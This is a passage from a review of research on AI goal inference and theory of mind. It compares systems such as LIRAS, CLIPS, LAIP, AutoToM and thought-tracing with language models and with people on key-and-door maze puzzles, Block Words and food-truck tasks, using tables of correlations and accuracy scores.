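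A text grid uses one character for each square. Arghal and colleagues used one to prompt a model to play a key-and-door maze, with a legend explaining that # is a wall and that A, D and K are the agent, a door and a key. The contents of each square are clear, but a model receives text as one long sequence, in which two vertically adjacent squares are a whole row apart. The rules in a prompt can also supply some of the reasoning that an observer would otherwise have to do. This prompt tells the player to fetch the key first if a door blocks the way, so an observer that read the same sentence would no longer have to work out why an agent picks up a key.

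A list of coordinates makes distances easy to compute but doesn't directly show which squares connect. The models in *Theory of Mind in Action* received both a grid and a list and had to follow a player's instructions. GPT-4o, with worked examples in its prompt, chose feasible actions somewhat more often than people did, so at least some models of that time could use a maze in this form.

*Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models keep track of a text grid with no agent's mind to consider. Each of six models received a grid of about 250 squares, a set of rules and a list of events, and had to write out the final grid. With no events, all six copied the grid almost perfectly. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of them, got every square right 95% of the time after one event but 13% of the time after 64. In problems where pieces slide until something blocks them, it got 41 of the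 96 grids with eight or more events exactly right.

These figures probably overstate the difficulty of the gem puzzle. A step in the puzzle changes fewer squares than many of these events do, and an observer can be wrong about a distant square without misjudging the goal. Still, a prompt that states at each pause where the agent is, which keys it holds and which doors are open will test goal inference more directly than one that requires the model to replay thirty moves.

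The text version of the Construction scenes comes close to this. It lists the objects' coordinates, the agent's moves and its position after each move, and includes a map drawn in text characters. *MindZero* uses it to test two methods that can't take images as input: AutoToM, and ThoughtTracing, in which a language model keeps and revises several guesses about an agent's mind. The table compares these methods with the same language models answering alone from the picture.

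| Language model | Alone, from the picture | ThoughtTracing, from text | AutoToM, from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.7% | 50.3% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% | 64.0% | 47.0% |

An accurate description in text was clearly not enough to solve the task. But the method changed along with the format, so the table doesn't show how well GPT-5.2 alone would have done with the text. Another comparison suggests that misreading the picture was part of GPT-5.2's problem. Reasoning before answering raised its score from 65.0% to 73.5% on household questions in text but made no difference on grid questions in pictures, as would be expected if it had misread the pictures.

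Having a language model describe the animation does not avoid the problem. Ying and colleagues tried this in 2025 with a scene where the player walks up a few steps and turns right. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that the player stepped down and then up. GPT-4o wrote that the player went left to collect a blue key, which never happened. The researchers left AutoToM out of their comparison because it would have been reasoning about the wrong events.

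Story tests are less demanding in this way. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used illustrated stories whose text contains everything needed to answer the questions. Claude Opus 4.7 answered every question about a story correctly in 92.5% of cases with the pictures and 93.2% without them.

### A language model that writes the model of the scene

Ying and colleagues' system, Language-Informed Rational Agent Synthesis (LIRAS), uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small vision-language model, to turn the rules and pictures into a formal description. A separate planning program then does the inference. It works in four steps.

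1. The language model translates the written rules into PDDL. If keys are reusable, for example, unlocking a door should leave the key in the player's hand.
2. It writes a short description of the agent. This lists the possible goals, what the agent can and can't see, and what each action might cost. If the agent sees everything, the description leaves out beliefs.
3. It reads the pictures. The system cuts each frame into grid squares and asks the language model what is in each one. It then works out which action would turn one frame into the next.
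4. The inference program considers every combination of goal, belief, reward and cost that the description allows. It weights each by the probability of the observed actions under the Boltzmann rule, using A* search to find the shortest routes.

The language model received a tutorial on the notation and one worked example, about a boy trying to reach balls and plates. Every task used the same prompts. The model sometimes made syntax errors or described objects that weren't there, so the system generated new versions until one ran from start to finish. However, a description that runs can still contain the wrong rule. Reading the pictures one square at a time reduced errors, but this works only if the scene is a grid.

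The inference program was developed from SIPS, but it doesn't use the short-sighted planner. It assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational and knows the shortest route, so it would probably have the same trouble as the earlier Boltzmann model when an agent wastes its only key.

### How closely the models matched people

Ying and colleagues recruited 100 people, 20 for each of five versions of the puzzle. The basic version has 32 scenes, the two-player version has 30, and the three versions with a changed key rule have 16 each. About ten people judged each scene in the basic and two-player versions, and up to twenty judged each scene in the other three.

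The models received the same pictures and instructions as the people, plus the grid size and a list of the possible actions. LIRAS built one formal description per scene. The three language models reasoned step by step, and the researchers averaged three answers from each because single answers varied more and matched people less well. Averaging more answers might not have helped much, since Wu and colleagues found that going from 5 to 50 answers per question made no real difference to the score of Gemma 4 26B, a newer model.

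The table gives the correlations with people's average judgements, with the noise ceiling in the last row.

| Observer | Basic | Two keys per door | Reusable keys | Keys open another colour | Two players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| o3 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| LIRAS | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
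| Noise ceiling | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

LIRAS matched people far better than Gemini 2.0 Flash did on its own, even though LIRAS relies on Gemini for all its reading. It also beat GPT-4o on every version. Its results were much closer to o3's. The paper's abstract says that LIRAS outperforms state-of-the-art models "across all domains", but o3 scored higher on the two-player version and on the version where keys open doors of another colour. Those differences are small and the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, so neither system has a clear lead. The paper's discussion more carefully says that LIRAS matches or outperforms such models on most tasks.

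LIRAS and o3 differ widely only on the reusable-keys version of the puzzle, where LIRAS scored 0.75 and o3 scored 0.52. On the other four versions, both systems average between 0.76 and 0.77. The intervals for reusable keys overlap slightly (0.61 to 0.83 for LIRAS and 0.34 to 0.69 for o3). If the errors in the two scores are independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison, and at least once in five comparisons about 14% of the time. The uncertainty could be smaller because both systems judged the same scenes, but sixteen scenes are a small sample for a firm conclusion.

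Gemini and GPT-4o did badly when keys opened doors of another colour, but o3 had some of its best results with this odd rule. The strangeness of a rule therefore can't explain o3's trouble with reusable keys. Reusable keys may be harder for o3 because one distant key can replace two nearby ones, so an observer has to compare whole routes again. When the colours change, an observer can relabel the doors and then reason as usual.

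The next table gives the results for the published food-truck and astronaut scenes, which the researchers also used.

| Observer | Food truck: beliefs | Food truck: desires | Astronaut: value of packages | Astronaut: effort of terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.15 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| o3 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| LIRAS | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

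The evidence favoring LIRAS over o3 is stronger here than on the puzzle. LIRAS leads by a wide margin in three of the four columns, and the intervals don't overlap in those three. o3 is slightly ahead in the fourth. The paper gives o3's average on the "classical" tasks as 0.63, but that figure covers all nine columns in both tables. On the food-truck and astronaut tasks alone, o3 averages about 0.53 and LIRAS 0.79.

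In the 2017 food-truck study, MotionHeuristic, a model that ignores mental states, scored 0.77 on beliefs and 0.62 on desires. It beat o3 on both, although its weights were fitted to people's answers. LIRAS did about as well as the study's hand-built model on beliefs but fell short of its 0.91 on desires, which is still a good result for a system not fitted to food-truck ratings.

o3 did worse on the old tasks than on the mostly new puzzle scenes, so familiarity with the published studies doesn't seem to have helped it. Wu and colleagues checked whether such familiarity helped newer models by asking them to name the paper behind each of 175 experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29, but how closely its guesses matched the real titles was not significantly related to how closely its answers matched people's.

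### What the inference program adds

LIRAS's results could come from better reading of the scene or better inference from it. To separate these explanations, Ying and colleagues tested an ablated version without the inference program. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the same kind of formal description as before, then answered the questions itself, given that description.

| Task | Gemini alone | Gemini with its formal description | Full LIRAS |
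|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle: basic | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Puzzle: two keys per door | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Puzzle: reusable keys | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Puzzle: keys open another colour | 0.12 | −0.11 | 0.74 |
| Puzzle: two players | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Food truck and astronaut, average of four | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.79 |

On the puzzle, the description helped Gemini in four of the five versions, most of all in the two-player version, where the score rose from 0.11 to 0.53. The average correlation over the five versions rose from 0.23 to 0.37, and adding the inference program raised it to 0.76. The researchers conclude that the ablated version did no better than Gemini alone, which is true of the food-truck and astronaut tasks but not of the puzzle.

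The description therefore helped Gemini somewhat, but most of the improvement came from the program that searches for routes and weighs the goals. An inverse planner working from the same descriptions matched people well, so the descriptions must have contained most of what an observer needed. Gemini's remaining errors came mainly from failing to work out what the agent's moves implied. It could have failed at planning routes, comparing goals or turning a judgement into probabilities. The ablation removes the whole inference program at once, so it doesn't show which of these went wrong.

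The ablation also doesn't explain why o3 scored lower than LIRAS on some tasks. LIRAS read the pictures one square at a time, while o3 received whole frames and no formal description. Its lower scores could therefore come from misread pictures, weaker inference or both. Giving o3 the description and asking for its own probabilities would have separated these causes. The same test on a current model would be more informative than its score on the pictures alone.

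### Errors in the models' explanations

A correlation doesn't show how a model reached its answer, so Ying and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning. They found widespread factual errors in the reasoning of Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't show o3's reasoning, so the researchers asked o3 to justify its answers. Those justifications also contained false or illogical statements, sometimes when o3's probabilities were close to people's.

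Their main example is the pair of scenes, described earlier, in which the player turns right towards a distant blue key. People favoured gem B under the ordinary rule but not when keys were reusable, whereas o3 rated A and B about equal under the ordinary rule and favoured B when keys were reusable.

When keys were reusable, Gemini wrote that the player hadn't moved towards any key or towards gem B, although the player was walking towards a key. GPT-4o stated that the player could only reach gem A by going right. The player did go right, which should have counted in favour of A, but GPT-4o gave A a probability of 5% and B 80%.

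A third explanation, apparently o3's, is better. It correctly describes the route to A, which is to fetch the key on the far right, come back and open two blue doors. It also notes that the player's position fits the start of that route. But it gives A only a 10% probability, compared with 60% for B, because the route to A is longer and needs a key.

The length of the route to A shouldn't count against A if the step to the right is equally sensible for both gems. A prior that favours nearby goals, like the one in *NIPE*, could still favour B, but it should also have favoured B under the ordinary rule. An explanation written after the answer may not describe how the model reached it, so the text is stronger evidence of a mistake in the justification than of what caused the 10%.

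## Where the candidate goals come from

The gem puzzle shows the observer every possible goal, and most other tests also provide a list, such as the three food trucks or the five to twenty words in earlier Block Words studies. In everyday life there is no such list. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a friend who gets up from the couch and walks to the kitchen. Before judging whether the friend wants a snack or some tea, an observer has to think of both possibilities.

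The computation needed for inverse planning grows in proportion to the number of goals the observer considers. With nine to eleven lettered blocks, an agent can spell about 150 to 800 English words, and an observer that considered every possible goal would have to plan for each word.

### Guessing a word from a few blocks

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extended SIPS, the algorithm that tracks a limited set of guesses, so that cues in the scene suggest new goals after every action. In Block Words the cue is a partly built word. A simple letter model, fitted to how often English words occur, completes it in the way a phone completes a half-typed message. Inverse planning then decides which suggestions to keep. Their main example goes like this:

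1. The agent puts the letter i on top of n, which stands on k. The tower now reads "ink", and the letter model proposes "pink".
2. The program plans for "pink" and finds that the moves so far fit it well, so this guess gets a high weight.
3. The agent puts t on top of p. The letter model would still propose "pink", since p is still an obvious letter to add. But an agent spelling "pink" needs p to be free and would have to take t off again, so the weight of "pink" falls sharply.
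4. The program draws a new set of guesses in proportion to their weights, and "pink" drops out.

A new guess starts with a weight equal to its prior times the probability of all the agent's moves so far given that guess, divided by the probability that the letter model would propose it. The division keeps a word from gaining more total weight just because the letter model proposes it often. If the model proposes one word ten times as often as another, and both have the same prior and explain the moves equally well, each copy of the first gets a tenth of the weight of each copy of the second.

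The researchers tested this on sixteen scenes with 100 people, who could type any English word of three to eight letters and remove guesses they no longer believed. The table compares three methods: the letter model alone, the combined method, and full inverse planning over every word the blocks can spell. It gives the computing time per action and the average probability assigned to the true word, with a quick planner and a more careful one.

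| Method | Quick planner: time, probability | Careful planner: time, probability |
|---|---|---|
| Letter model alone, 2 guesses | 0.0004 s, 0.145 (no planner) | – |
| Combined, 2 guesses | 0.08 s, 0.177 | 0.32 s, 0.186 |
| Combined, 20 guesses | 0.44 s, 0.173 | 2.14 s, 0.204 |
| Every possible word | 7.31 s, 0.153 | 37.95 s, 0.186 |

With two guesses and the quick planner, the combined method was about ninety times faster than full inference and at least as accurate. An approximation wouldn't normally beat the exact calculation, but the letter model probably favours the kind of word the designers built their scenes around, and average probability doesn't penalise overconfidence. With only two guesses, the results also varied widely between runs. The probability of the true word had a standard deviation of 0.22 with the quick planner, which is more than its average. Using fifty guesses reduced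 the standard deviation to 0.05.

The researchers compared each method with people by measuring how much their probabilities overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. They avoided the usual correlation because two observers who both gave zero probability to hundreds of words would look similar even if they disagreed about the rest. The combined method scored 0.33 to 0.36, full inference 0.31, and the letter model alone 0.30 to 0.32. Two halves of the participants overlapped at 0.44. The differences between the methods are small, and the researchers chose the settings that brought the methods closest to the same people's answers. The scenes designed to separate the methods provide better evidence. In scenes like the "pink" example, people and the combined method were both considerably more accurate than the letter model alone, so people were evidently checking their guesses against the agent's moves.

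People also made mistakes that full inference avoids. In one scene, the first few blocks suggested "atom" and "custom", and people held on to those words after the moves stopped supporting them. The combined method did the same with two guesses.

The model fit people's responses best with just two guesses, which suggests that people consider very few goals at a time. But the experiment encouraged short lists. A correct answer earned ten cents divided by the number of words on the participant's list, and the analysis excluded 139 of the 800 sets of responses because the participant had never removed a word after adding it. Participants may well have had more words in mind than they kept on their lists.

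### Language models as a source of guesses

A language model can suggest goals for almost any scene because it was trained on text about so many human activities, whereas a letter model can only suggest words. Three systems from 2025 use a language model to suggest goals. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) present language-model-augmented inverse planning (LAIP) in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also chooses which mental states to consider. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) present thought-tracing in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*. Thought-tracing borrows the structure of SIPS but writes its guesses as sentences.

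| System | What the language model does | What ordinary code computes |
|---|---|---|
| LAIP | Proposes goals or preferences and estimates how likely each action is under each one | The posterior, by Bayes' rule |
| AutoToM | Extracts events from the text, proposes which mental states matter and what values they could take, and estimates each probability that links them | The posterior, how uncertain it is, and whether to expand the model |
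| Thought-tracing | Works out what the agent saw, proposes and updates four guesses, rates how well each explains the latest action, and writes a summary | Weights from the ratings, and which guesses to copy or drop |

LIRAS uses a planner to work out how likely each action is, but in these other systems the language model supplies those probabilities too. They can therefore handle situations for which nobody has written a planner. However, if the language model is wrong about routes, it will also be wrong about how strongly an action supports each goal.

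Gelpí and colleagues tested LAIP on a version of the food-truck problem. An agent passes a Chinese restaurant, walks on until it sees that the Japanese one is closed, and returns to eat Chinese food. The best explanation, out of twenty possible ones, is that it likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o gave this explanation a probability of 1.2% when asked directly and 11.9% when it went through LAIP's steps in a single answer. Full LAIP, also using GPT-4o, gave it 48.4%. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent turned back anyway, LAIP gave the same explanation only 0.3%.

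A second experiment used ten routes and seven language models, all since superseded. The researchers compared each system's probabilities with those of an optimal Bayesian observer. This observer assumes that each restaurant is open with probability 0.95 and that the agent heads for its favourite by the shortest route, apart from a random move 1% of the time. The table gives the correlations.

| Language model | LAIP, with Bayes' rule in code | LAIP, with the language model applying Bayes' rule | Language model reasoning step by step |
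|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | −0.09 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.68 | −0.06 | not run |
| Mixtral | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

The weaker models needed code to do the arithmetic. GPT-4o did not, and it gained mainly from having to estimate how likely each action would be under each explanation before reaching a conclusion. But every system received the same list of explanations, so the experiment tests how well LAIP weighs explanations, not how well it proposes them. The study also has no human answers for this task.

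A third experiment did require LAIP to generate the possible preferences itself. Carol has to book a restaurant for her colleague Alice. She doesn't know Alice's tastes, but has seen what she eats on four occasions. On three of them Alice has little choice, for instance because she is ill or in a very small town. LAIP gave a combined probability of 0.37 to Thai and Indian food, two of Alice's true favourites, while GPT-4o alone gave them 0.05 and mostly inferred that she liked plain or cheap food. LAIP was right to discount meals that Alice hadn't really chosen. However, Alice picked Thai food once, and LAIP gave Indian food almost the same probability. This probably reflects what the language model associates with people who like Thai food more than anything Alice did. The experiment also used only one story, with another language model playing Alice.

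AutoToM starts with as few mental states as the question seems to need and looks only at the latest event. If the answer is too uncertain, it tries adding a goal, a belief or an observation, and then an earlier event. It scores each version of the model by

U = −H − α × (number of mental states in the model)

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one answer has all the probability, and α sets the price of a more complicated model. On five sets of theory-of-mind questions, AutoToM with GPT-4o averaged 80.9%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone and 82.7% for a version in which researchers chose the mental states by hand. So the automatic choice cost very little. A later version of *AutoToM* reports that the system also beat large reasoning models and gave confidence estimates similar to people's.

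The scoring rule rewards certainty even when the right answer is uncertain. In the scene with three gems and one key, the correct probabilities after the first step are 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47, which have an entropy of 0.88. A faulty model that answered 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 would have an entropy of 0.39 and a better score. The rule suits questions with one correct answer much better than scenes that are meant to stay ambiguous.

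The advantage of this kind of structure also depends on the task. In the *MindZero* tests, AutoToM with Gemini 3 Flash did better than Gemini alone on the household questions but worse on the grid questions.

Results from thought-tracing are the clearest sign that proposing goals is a separate difficulty. Kim and colleagues used the method on questions about a person searching a home for an object. The table shows how often four language models from early 2025 correctly answered questions about the person's beliefs and goals, as a percentage.

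| Language model | Beliefs: alone, with tracing | Goals: alone, with tracing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.5, 78.4 | 39.8, 37.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.0, 59.8 | 42.9, 27.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.6, 75.5 | 28.6, 21.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 51.0, 60.8 | 32.7, 29.6 |

Tracing improved all four models' answers about beliefs but worsened their answers about goals. Some of the paper's overall averages don't quite match their component scores, so the smaller differences deserve little weight, but the pattern is consistent. When the models also reasoned step by step after tracing, three of the four did better on goals than they had with neither method.

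Kim and colleagues found a common cause of the errors. When the person kept coming across an object without touching it, the language models proposed that object as the goal. They should have ruled it out first, because the person probably didn't want it, just as an agent that walks past the red gem probably doesn't want the gem. The models seem to have proposed whatever the text mentioned often.

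### Goals that people invent

Picking up a gem and spelling a word are simple goals, since the agent either succeeds or doesn't. People also make up goals with bonuses, penalties and conditions. For *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues collected 394 such goals from people playing a computer game. The player launches a ball at a chosen angle and power into a scene with bins, conveyor belts, magnets and portals. Each participant invented a goal, said how many points each outcome was worth, and recorded at least six attempts. One goal gave ten points for landing the ball in a basket and two for breaking a box on the way. Another gave points for getting the ball over the conveyors and into a bin, and deducted five for hitting the portal.

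The researchers turned each goal into a short program that scores a shot. A language model drafted each program, and the researchers corrected it where necessary. They then tested whether an algorithm could match a person's attempts to the right goal from among two to eight goals that people had invented for the same scene. For each goal, the algorithm simulated all 36,000 combinations of angle and power. It gave higher-scoring shots a higher probability, and spread some of that probability to neighbouring shots to allow for near misses. It then picked the goal that made the recorded attempts most likely.

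The algorithm beat chance for every list length and in every scene, but it was far from perfect, partly because a single shot gives little information about the goal. On goals held back for testing, the average log loss was 9.61, compared with 10.49 for a guess spread evenly over all the shots. This means a typical attempt was only about 2.4 times as probable under its true goal as at random. Goals invented for the same scene often reward similar shots, and some people may have deliberately shown a range of outcomes instead of aiming for the best score each time.

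The test also left out goals for which the inventor had scored on fewer than two attempts, so it does not cover people who keep missing what they are aiming for. The algorithm chose from a list of candidate goals, and Davidson and colleagues leave to future work the harder task of writing the goal program from the attempts alone.

### The goal that nobody proposed

The probabilities of the listed goals add up to one whether or not the true goal is among them. Suppose an observer of the three-gem scene never thinks of the yellow gem. This observer gives blue a probability of 0.88 after the agent's first step towards the key and 0.98 after the second. With yellow on the list, blue would have stayed near one half. Leaving out yellow has made the observer nearly certain of blue, even though the agent may well want yellow.

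The posterior doesn't reveal this. The total that Bayes' rule divides by can, because it measures how well the listed goals together explain the moves, but it does so late. With red and blue equally likely at the start, the two steps have a total probability of 0.39, while an agent moving at random would take them with probability 0.25. The list therefore seems to explain the agent well until the agent turns towards the yellow gem's door.

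Evidence can make an unlikely goal seem more likely only if the observer has considered that goal. One of the Block Words scenes shows this in people. The agent was spelling "chump", with moves that made "jump" and "hump" look likely. Most people didn't think of "chump" until the last action, and the combined method with two guesses didn't propose it until then either. Full inference gave "chump" a noticeable probability two actions earlier, despite its low prior.

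Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deal with this by proposing new words after every action, so a word missed early can still be proposed as the tower grows. Making more guesses at each step helps most when the cues are poor. With cues from a randomly chosen tower, going from two guesses to fifty raised the average probability of the true word from 0.115 to 0.160. With cues from the tower the agent had just worked on, two guesses gave 0.163, and fifty added only a little.

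Thought-tracing paraphrases its guesses when they become too similar. This changes the wording but doesn't correct a wrong goal. Kim and colleagues also tried having the language model correct its earlier guesses at each step, but this lowered the scores of all three models they tested on the questions about the searching person.

Another remedy is to add "something else" to the list of candidate goals. One of LAIP's twenty guesses about Alice was that her favourite cuisine was something unexpected, which finished with a probability of 0.06. It is hard to say how an agent with an unknown goal would behave, but in the three-gem scene an observer could assume that it moves at random. If red, blue and "something else" start out equal, blue reaches only 0.75 after two steps, instead of 0.98. Each later step towards the yellow gem's door would multiply the odds of "something else" against blue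 by about four. The observer would learn that a goal was missing from the list but would still have to work out which one.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses the failures of earlier guesses about a demonstrator's intention to produce better ones. A vision-language model takes one to three demonstrations and writes several programs that might describe the intention. A planner scores each program by how sensible the demonstration would have been if that program were correct. The language model then uses the scores, along with details such as which subgoal the demonstration failed to meet, to write a new set of programs.

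In a simulated world of coloured blocks, programs inferred from three demonstrations of a spatial task produced the right behaviour in new scenes 59% of the time. This fell to 22% when the language model had to revise its programs without the planner's scores. Letting the model submit more programs under that condition helped little, because it rarely wrote a plausible one.

On a real robot, the full system recovered the true intention in three of four tasks, and the versions without the planner's scores recovered none. The full system succeeded on the same three tasks whether it had one demonstration or three. This would happen if the right program for the fourth task never came up, though four tasks are too few to be sure. The paper also acknowledges that its loop, unlike the weights in open-ended SIPS, doesn't correct for which programs the language model tends to write, so its final scores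 rank the programs it found but aren't true probabilities.

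## Tests in which the AI must act on what it infers

An observer of the three-gem scene can score well by answering that the player is equally likely to want the blue gem or the yellow one. An assistant in the same maze has to choose whether to fetch a key, open a door or wait. Researchers judge it by whether the other player gets the gem and how much effort that takes. People who want help usually ask for it, so the assistant also has their requests as evidence, which most observers lack.

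### An instruction as evidence

In 2023, Ying and colleagues built a two-player puzzle in which a robot helps a human reach one of four gems. The system under test, which did not yet play the robot, watched both players and inferred their shared goal from their moves and the human's opening instruction.

The model treats the two players as a single agent with one goal and one joint plan. For each gem g, it works out the best joint plan, π, and then computes

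P(g | u, moves) ∝ P(g) × P(u | π) × P(moves | π)

where u is the instruction. The probability of the moves comes from the Boltzmann formula. To get the probability of the instruction, the program lists the important things the robot must do under the plan, such as handing over a blue key, and leaves out ordinary steps. A small version of GPT-3 then estimates how likely a person who wanted those things done would be to use these words. Nobody asks the language model which gem the player wants.

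Suppose the human asks for the blue key, which is needed only in the plans for the blue and yellow gems. For illustration, assume that a player who wanted either gem would use these words with probability 0.4, and a player who wanted red or green with probability 0.02. With equal priors, the probabilities of blue and yellow rise to 0.48 each. The human then takes a step towards the yellow and red gems and away from the other two. If a step towards the player's goal has probability 0.88 and a step away from it 0.12, yellow rises to 0.84 and blue falls to 0.11. The step alone would have left yellow and red tied at 0.44, so both the words and the step are needed to single out yellow as the likely goal.

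In one scene, the human can walk straight to the green gem, while the robot and the other three gems are behind locked doors. The human asks the robot to unlock the blue door, which someone who wanted the green gem would have no reason to do. People and the model immediately favoured the yellow and blue gems, which are nearest that door. People who saw the same animation without the instruction still thought the human might want the green gem after the robot had picked up the blue key.

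The table shows the average probability given to the true gem at the first pause, before anyone had moved, and at the middle and last pauses.

| Observer | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People without it | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model with the instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model without it | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The model's answers correlated with people's at 0.965 when both had the instruction and at 0.925 when neither did. When only the people had it, the correlation was still 0.87. An observer that ignores the instruction can therefore score well on this test, because by the later pauses the goal is clear from the moves. The first pause is a much better test of whether an observer has understood the instruction.

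### Which red key?

In their 2024 study of instructions, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have the system act as the robot. Cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS) uses nearly the same model of the human, with two changes. First, it doesn't treat its own moves as evidence of what the human wants. If it did, it might conclude from having stood still that the human wanted a gem that required no help. Second, it assumes people mention only some of what they need, so a request for one key doesn't imply that one key is enough.

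In one problem, the human asks "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how CLIPS chooses:

1. It works out a joint plan for each gem. Suppose the plan for the red gem uses key 1, the plan for yellow uses key 2 and the plan for blue uses key 4. The green gem needs no red key.
2. It weighs the words. They fit the first three plans equally well and make green very unlikely.
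3. It weighs the route. Before speaking, the human took two steps that were right for yellow and wrong for red and blue. With the same step probabilities as before, yellow is now at 0.96 and red and blue are at 0.02 each.
4. It compares the expected cost of each action. If the right key leaves 10 moves to go and a wrong one leaves 20, fetching key 2 costs 10.4 moves on average and fetching either of the others costs 19.8.

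In the actual problem, CLIPS also inferred that the human wanted the yellow gem and fetched key 2. An assistant that takes the words literally could bring any of the three keys. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, answered that a request for the red key suggested the red gem, although a key's colour indicates only which doors it opens.

CLIPS can also help when the goal is still unclear, because it minimises the expected number of moves across the possible goals. In another problem, the human asks for a red door to be unlocked, and there are two. Door 3 leads to both the blue and the green gem, but door 2 does not. Suppose blue has a probability of 0.6 and green 0.4. If opening door 2 leaves blue 8 moves away and green 30, the average is 16.8. If opening door 3 leaves either gem 12 moves away, door 3 is the better choice, even though door 2 is better for the likelier goal. CLIPS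 chose door 3. The researchers also tested an assistant that picks one goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and plans for it. That assistant was less safe in this problem, but it sometimes helped in the one problem where CLIPS had inferred the wrong goal.

The study compared CLIPS with several other assistants and with 100 people, who each judged 15 of the 30 problems. In the table, precision is the share of the chosen keys or doors that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct ones that were chosen. Plan length is relative to CLIPS.

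| Assistant | Probability of true gem | Precision | Recall | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| CLIPS, instruction only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| CLIPS, moves only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal, most efficient reading | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| Literal, any matching key or door | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |
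| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |

The plan lengths make CLIPS look better than it is, because its simulated partner followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes, and because the literal assistants stopped once they had carried out the instruction, leaving the human to do the rest. The comparison with human judgements avoids both problems. CLIPS's inferences correlated with people's average judgements at 0.93 for the goal and 0.96 for the choice of key or door, compared with 0.10 and 0.11 for GPT-4V.

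GPT-4V, which newer models have since replaced, saw only the last frame of each animation. It invented labels for keys and misread which doors blocked which gems, but it reasoned sensibly that keys open doors and doors lead to gems. Its low scores are therefore stronger evidence of errors in reading the maze than of an inability to reason about what the human wanted.

CLIPS also worked in a simulated household, where the possible goals included setting a table and preparing food. When someone puts out three plates and asks for the forks and knives, the assistant has to infer that they want three of each. CLIPS fetched everything needed in all 25 problems, with a precision of 0.87. The literal assistant's plans were about one and a half times as long as CLIPS's.

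### Language models as the assistant

*Theory of Mind in Action*, from July 2025, adapts sixteen of these mazes into a task called Instruction Inference. In eight of its twenty scenarios the instruction is clear, in six it leaves out something the assistant needs to know, and in six it has more than one possible meaning. The assistant, Tomcat, is a language model given one of two prompts. The *commonsense prompt* explains the rules and works through two problems with their grids. The *few-shot prompt* instead gives seven worked examples of the reasoning, without grids, and adds rules, such as to infer which gem the human wants.

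Fifty-two students each did ten scenarios and were given the same information as in the commonsense prompt. The students and the models wrote their plans instead of carrying them out. The table gives three of the study's measures as percentages. "Goal" is how often the answer matched the human's goal, "actions" is the share of the assistant's own actions that were optimal, and "plan" is how often the whole plan, including the human's next steps, was in the correct order.

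| Assistant | Goal | Actions | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, commonsense prompt | 50 | 55 | 25 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot prompt | 85 | 93 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-R1, commonsense prompt | 60 | 74 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1, few-shot prompt | 80 | 74 | 70 |
| Gemma 3 27B, commonsense prompt | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 27B, few-shot prompt | 30 | 51 | 30 |
| Students | 80 | 86 | 71 |

The researchers conclude that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 with the few-shot prompt performed comparably to people, but the students didn't get the seven examples or the extra rules. With the same information, GPT-4o found the goal 50% of the time and the students 80%. Twenty scenarios are also too few to show that two scores are equal, since one scenario changes a model's score by five percentage points. All three models are now old, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

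Scoring goals and actions separately is more informative. The few-shot prompt raised DeepSeek-R1's goal score from 60% to 80% but left its action score unchanged. In one scenario, the human needs two red keys but asks for one. With either prompt, DeepSeek-R1 fetched the nearer key and wrongly stated that walls blocked the way to the other. Knowing the goal doesn't correct this kind of mistake about the map.

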